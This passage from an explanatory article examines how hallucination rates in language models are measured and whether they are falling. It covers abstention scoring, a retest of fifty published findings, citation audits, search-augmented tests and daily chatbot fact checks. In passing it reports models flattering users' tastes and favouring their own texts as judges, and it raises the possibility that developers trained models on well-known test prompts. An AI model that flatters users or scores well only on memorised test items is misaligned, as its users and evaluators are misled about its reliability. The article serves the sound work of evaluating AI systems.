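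Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, which it uses to rank models overall. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of that index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 per cent. For a model with Carbon's results, one more guess would raise the combined score only if it were more than 58 per cent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to penalise wrong answers in this way. We can't tell from the scores whether Google's models improved because Google trained them for the new scoring.

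The company has gone further in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Each piece of work must meet 44 to 90 criteria, and a single material hallucination reduces its main score to zero. Harvey had found that experts often chose between two thorough answers on the basis of hallucinations. However, the check covers only claims about the case and its documents, not citations of statutes and earlier cases, so a memo that invented a precedent could still pass.

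In a long answer, a cautious model can also leave out things it would otherwise have gotten wrong. AA-Omniscience contains only short questions, so its results don't show whether Carbon would write a more complete survey than GPT-5.5 or only a more cautious one.

### Fifty findings, tested again

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55 per cent of the works did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still do.

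This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, tested again on 20 models. Eight developers had released these models between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the results by release date and compared its value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect:

relative effect = effect on the trend line / effect in the original paper

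They call a finding "expired" if this ratio is a fifth or less. If the effect is the share of invented references, the label would apply to any share up to 11 per cent (a fifth of 55). Individual models could be well above that, because the label depends only on the trend line.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Invented references, miscounted letters, facts missed in the middle of long texts |
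| Weakened | 17 | The reversal curse, two-step questions, false statements in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges' preference for their own writing, praise that follows the user's tastes, uneven random numbers |

The expired findings are mostly failures of capability that developers could see and correct. The findings on the reversal curse and two-step questions, where a model has the facts but fails to connect them, have weakened but still hold. This roughly fits the idea that getting a model to use what it knows is harder than filling a gap in its training data, but the 50 findings were not designed to compare the two.

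UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that models now favour their own texts over those of other models and people more strongly than before. This matters because many hallucination tests use a language model as the judge.

*Nature* reported the analysis in November 2026, but it is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. Another weakness is that the findings were famous, so developers had good reason to correct these particular faults, and later models may have been trained on the published prompts. A model that has learned to count the letters in the best-known examples may still fail on others. Testing models on new prompts of the same kind would show whether the underlying problem had gone.

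*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections, found that references to works that don't exist rose sharply once language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates 146,932 of them in 2025 alone. They were especially frequent in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Moderators and journals caught only some of them.

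Both results can be true. If the share of invented references fell from 55 to 1 per cent while people asked models for a hundred times as many references, the total number of invented references would still rise by about 80 per cent. Many people also use older models, a point Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, made about the retest, according to UA.News. The audit's estimate is for 2025, so it can't show what the models of late 2026 have changed.

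The invented references also gave disproportionate credit to men and to scholars who were already prominent. A model that fills gaps with probable names would tend to favour these groups, and the same tendency could lead it to leave Thorvik out of a survey. A reference to a real but overfamiliar paper would pass any check for invented sources, so the decline in invented references doesn't show that this bias has declined.

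### What changes when a model can search

When a model has a search tool, it decides whether to search and writes a query, the search engine returns pages, and the model writes an answer with text from those pages in its prompt. As in a chain of reasoning, a mistake at any step can make the answer false or incomplete.

A model needs some knowledge of a topic to write a useful search query. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find nothing useful.

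Web search can greatly reduce errors when it finds the right page. In the FACTS tests, Claude 4.5 Opus gave wrong answers to more than half of the closed-book questions but only a tenth of the questions for which it could search. Those answers were short. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers, in which the model had to cite a source for its factual claims.

The test starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question. In the first three subjects, the checking software takes five claims from every answer and searches for the cited works, reading the full text where it can. A claim passes only if the source exists, the citation is accurate and the source supports the claim. The software judges each coding answer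 as a whole.

Even with web search, the best systems, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had a hallucination rate of about 30 per cent. If each claim had a 30 per cent chance of failing independently, only 17 per cent of answers with five claims would have no failures. However, the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and newer models have since replaced both.

Search reduced the number of false or inaccurate references. More often, though, the source was real but didn't support the claim, and search did much less to prevent this, especially when the source was a PDF of a research paper. One of the project's examples describes SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the correct paper. But the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time, so a reader who checked only that it existed would have missed the error.

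This makes the near disappearance of invented references less reassuring. The 2023 study tested whether the cited works existed, and a model can cite only real works while misreporting every one of them. Invented titles are also easier to catch, because a search finds nothing, whereas catching a misreported paper requires the reader to open it and find the relevant passage.

Fan and colleagues found that models tended to abstain when a question was about something wholly invented, but had more trouble with obscure things that had left some trace in the training text. They call this a dangerous middle zone, where a question seems answerable and the model fills in the missing details with likely ones. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how this could happen, since a slightly familiar name can switch off the tendency to decline. A test made of invented names, such as Edda Thorvik's,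 would therefore overestimate how well a model abstains.

In the subjects that required citations, the models made more errors in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models building on their own earlier mistakes, and report that between 3 and 20 per cent of incorrect references reappeared. Repetition at that rate can explain only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details. In coding, where the follow-ups narrowed a broad task to a specific one, errors fell in later turns.

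More reasoning helped the GPT models but made no difference for DeepSeek's, and it sometimes increased the risk of errors by making answers longer. A user can at least avoid the repeated references by asking about a doubtful source in a new conversation.

### Twenty-two questions a day

HalluHard's questions are hard by design. Full Fact tested more ordinary ones in the summer of 2026, when it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. That comes to about 7,700 answers. One question was whether people in the UK need identification to vote. The chatbots were generally accurate and resisted well-established misinformation, as TRT Haber reports, but they also made confident mistakes:

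| Question | Wrong answer | Correct information | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK's prime minister? | Keir Starmer (DeepSeek, 15 September) | Andy Burnham had taken over in July | Outdated fact |
| How much do asylum seekers get a week? | £8.86 (Gemini and Claude, among others) | The rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025 | Outdated fact |
| When did England last win a major football trophy? | 2022 (several chatbots, on some days) | The women's team won the European Championship in 2025 | Outdated fact |
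| How many migrants came in small boats in the first half of 2026? | 12,210 (Gemini, 4 August) | The figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August | Wrong calculation |

Web search should prevent outdated answers like these, provided the chatbot searches and finds a current page. DeepSeek's answer about the prime minister would have been right before July, so it probably came from its training data or from an old page. Better search would have prevented Gemini's wrong calculation about the boats only if it had found the exact total.

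The football answers show why it was worth repeating the questions. Several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so consistently. If a chatbot is wrong on one day in ten, a single test will miss the fault nine times out of ten, while 70 daily tests will almost certainly find it. A user who gets a correct answer one day may still get a wrong one the next.

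The remaining type is missing context. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said that answers were often incomplete, lacked context or had weak sources, but none of the four examples is a clear case of missing context. An answer about voting would be a clear case if it listed the accepted documents but didn't mention that voters can apply for a free certificate.

Morris thinks the main problem is that current and outdated answers sound equally confident. He wants companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. That would deal with three of the four examples. OpenAI replied that improving accuracy was a priority and that its newer models continued to make fewer errors.

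### A fault removed, or errors moved

These results support two readings. One is that models are learning more facts and getting better at judging when they lack one, so people will eventually see few false statements whatever they ask. The other is that developers correct the failures that researchers publicise, but users and testers then turn to harder requests, where the models fail again.

If developers are removing the fault, models that improve on one test should also improve on new tests that nobody trained for. They should abstain on unfamiliar obscure questions as well as on familiar ones, and make fewer unsupported claims as well as inventing fewer references. If errors are instead moving elsewhere, scores on old tests should approach perfect while each new test starts with a high error rate, and the remaining errors should be types that the old tests didn't count.

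Gemini 4 Carbon is the best evidence that the problem can be removed. Artificial Analysis took out the easy questions and added new ones, yet Carbon answered only about one in 20 wrongly. If errors depended only on how hard the questions were, it should have made far more. The fall in Google's hallucination rates is also too large for greater knowledge alone to explain, since Carbon got no more questions right than several models with much higher hallucination rates.

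HalluHard fits the second reading better. The models of early 2026 could usually find a real paper, and their errors had shifted to claims about its contents. Leading models' error rates also rose on Vectara's harder collection of articles. Such results are weaker evidence than they look, though, because testers choose questions that current models fail. A new test will therefore nearly always start with a high error rate, even if models make fewer mistakes on the requests people actually send.

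The first reading is more convincing for short factual questions, and the second is more convincing for long answers with citations. Neither has been tested properly on omissions, because AA-Omniscience has no long answers and HalluHard checks only the claims in an answer.

A fairer comparison would use a random sample of real requests, with a new sample drawn every few months. Experts would check the answers by the same rules each time, counting false claims, unsupported citations and important omissions separately. New models would also be tested on the old samples. If errors kept falling on the old samples but stayed level on the new ones, people would be asking harder questions as fast as the models improved. If errors fell on both the old and new samples, developers would be reducing the problem itself.
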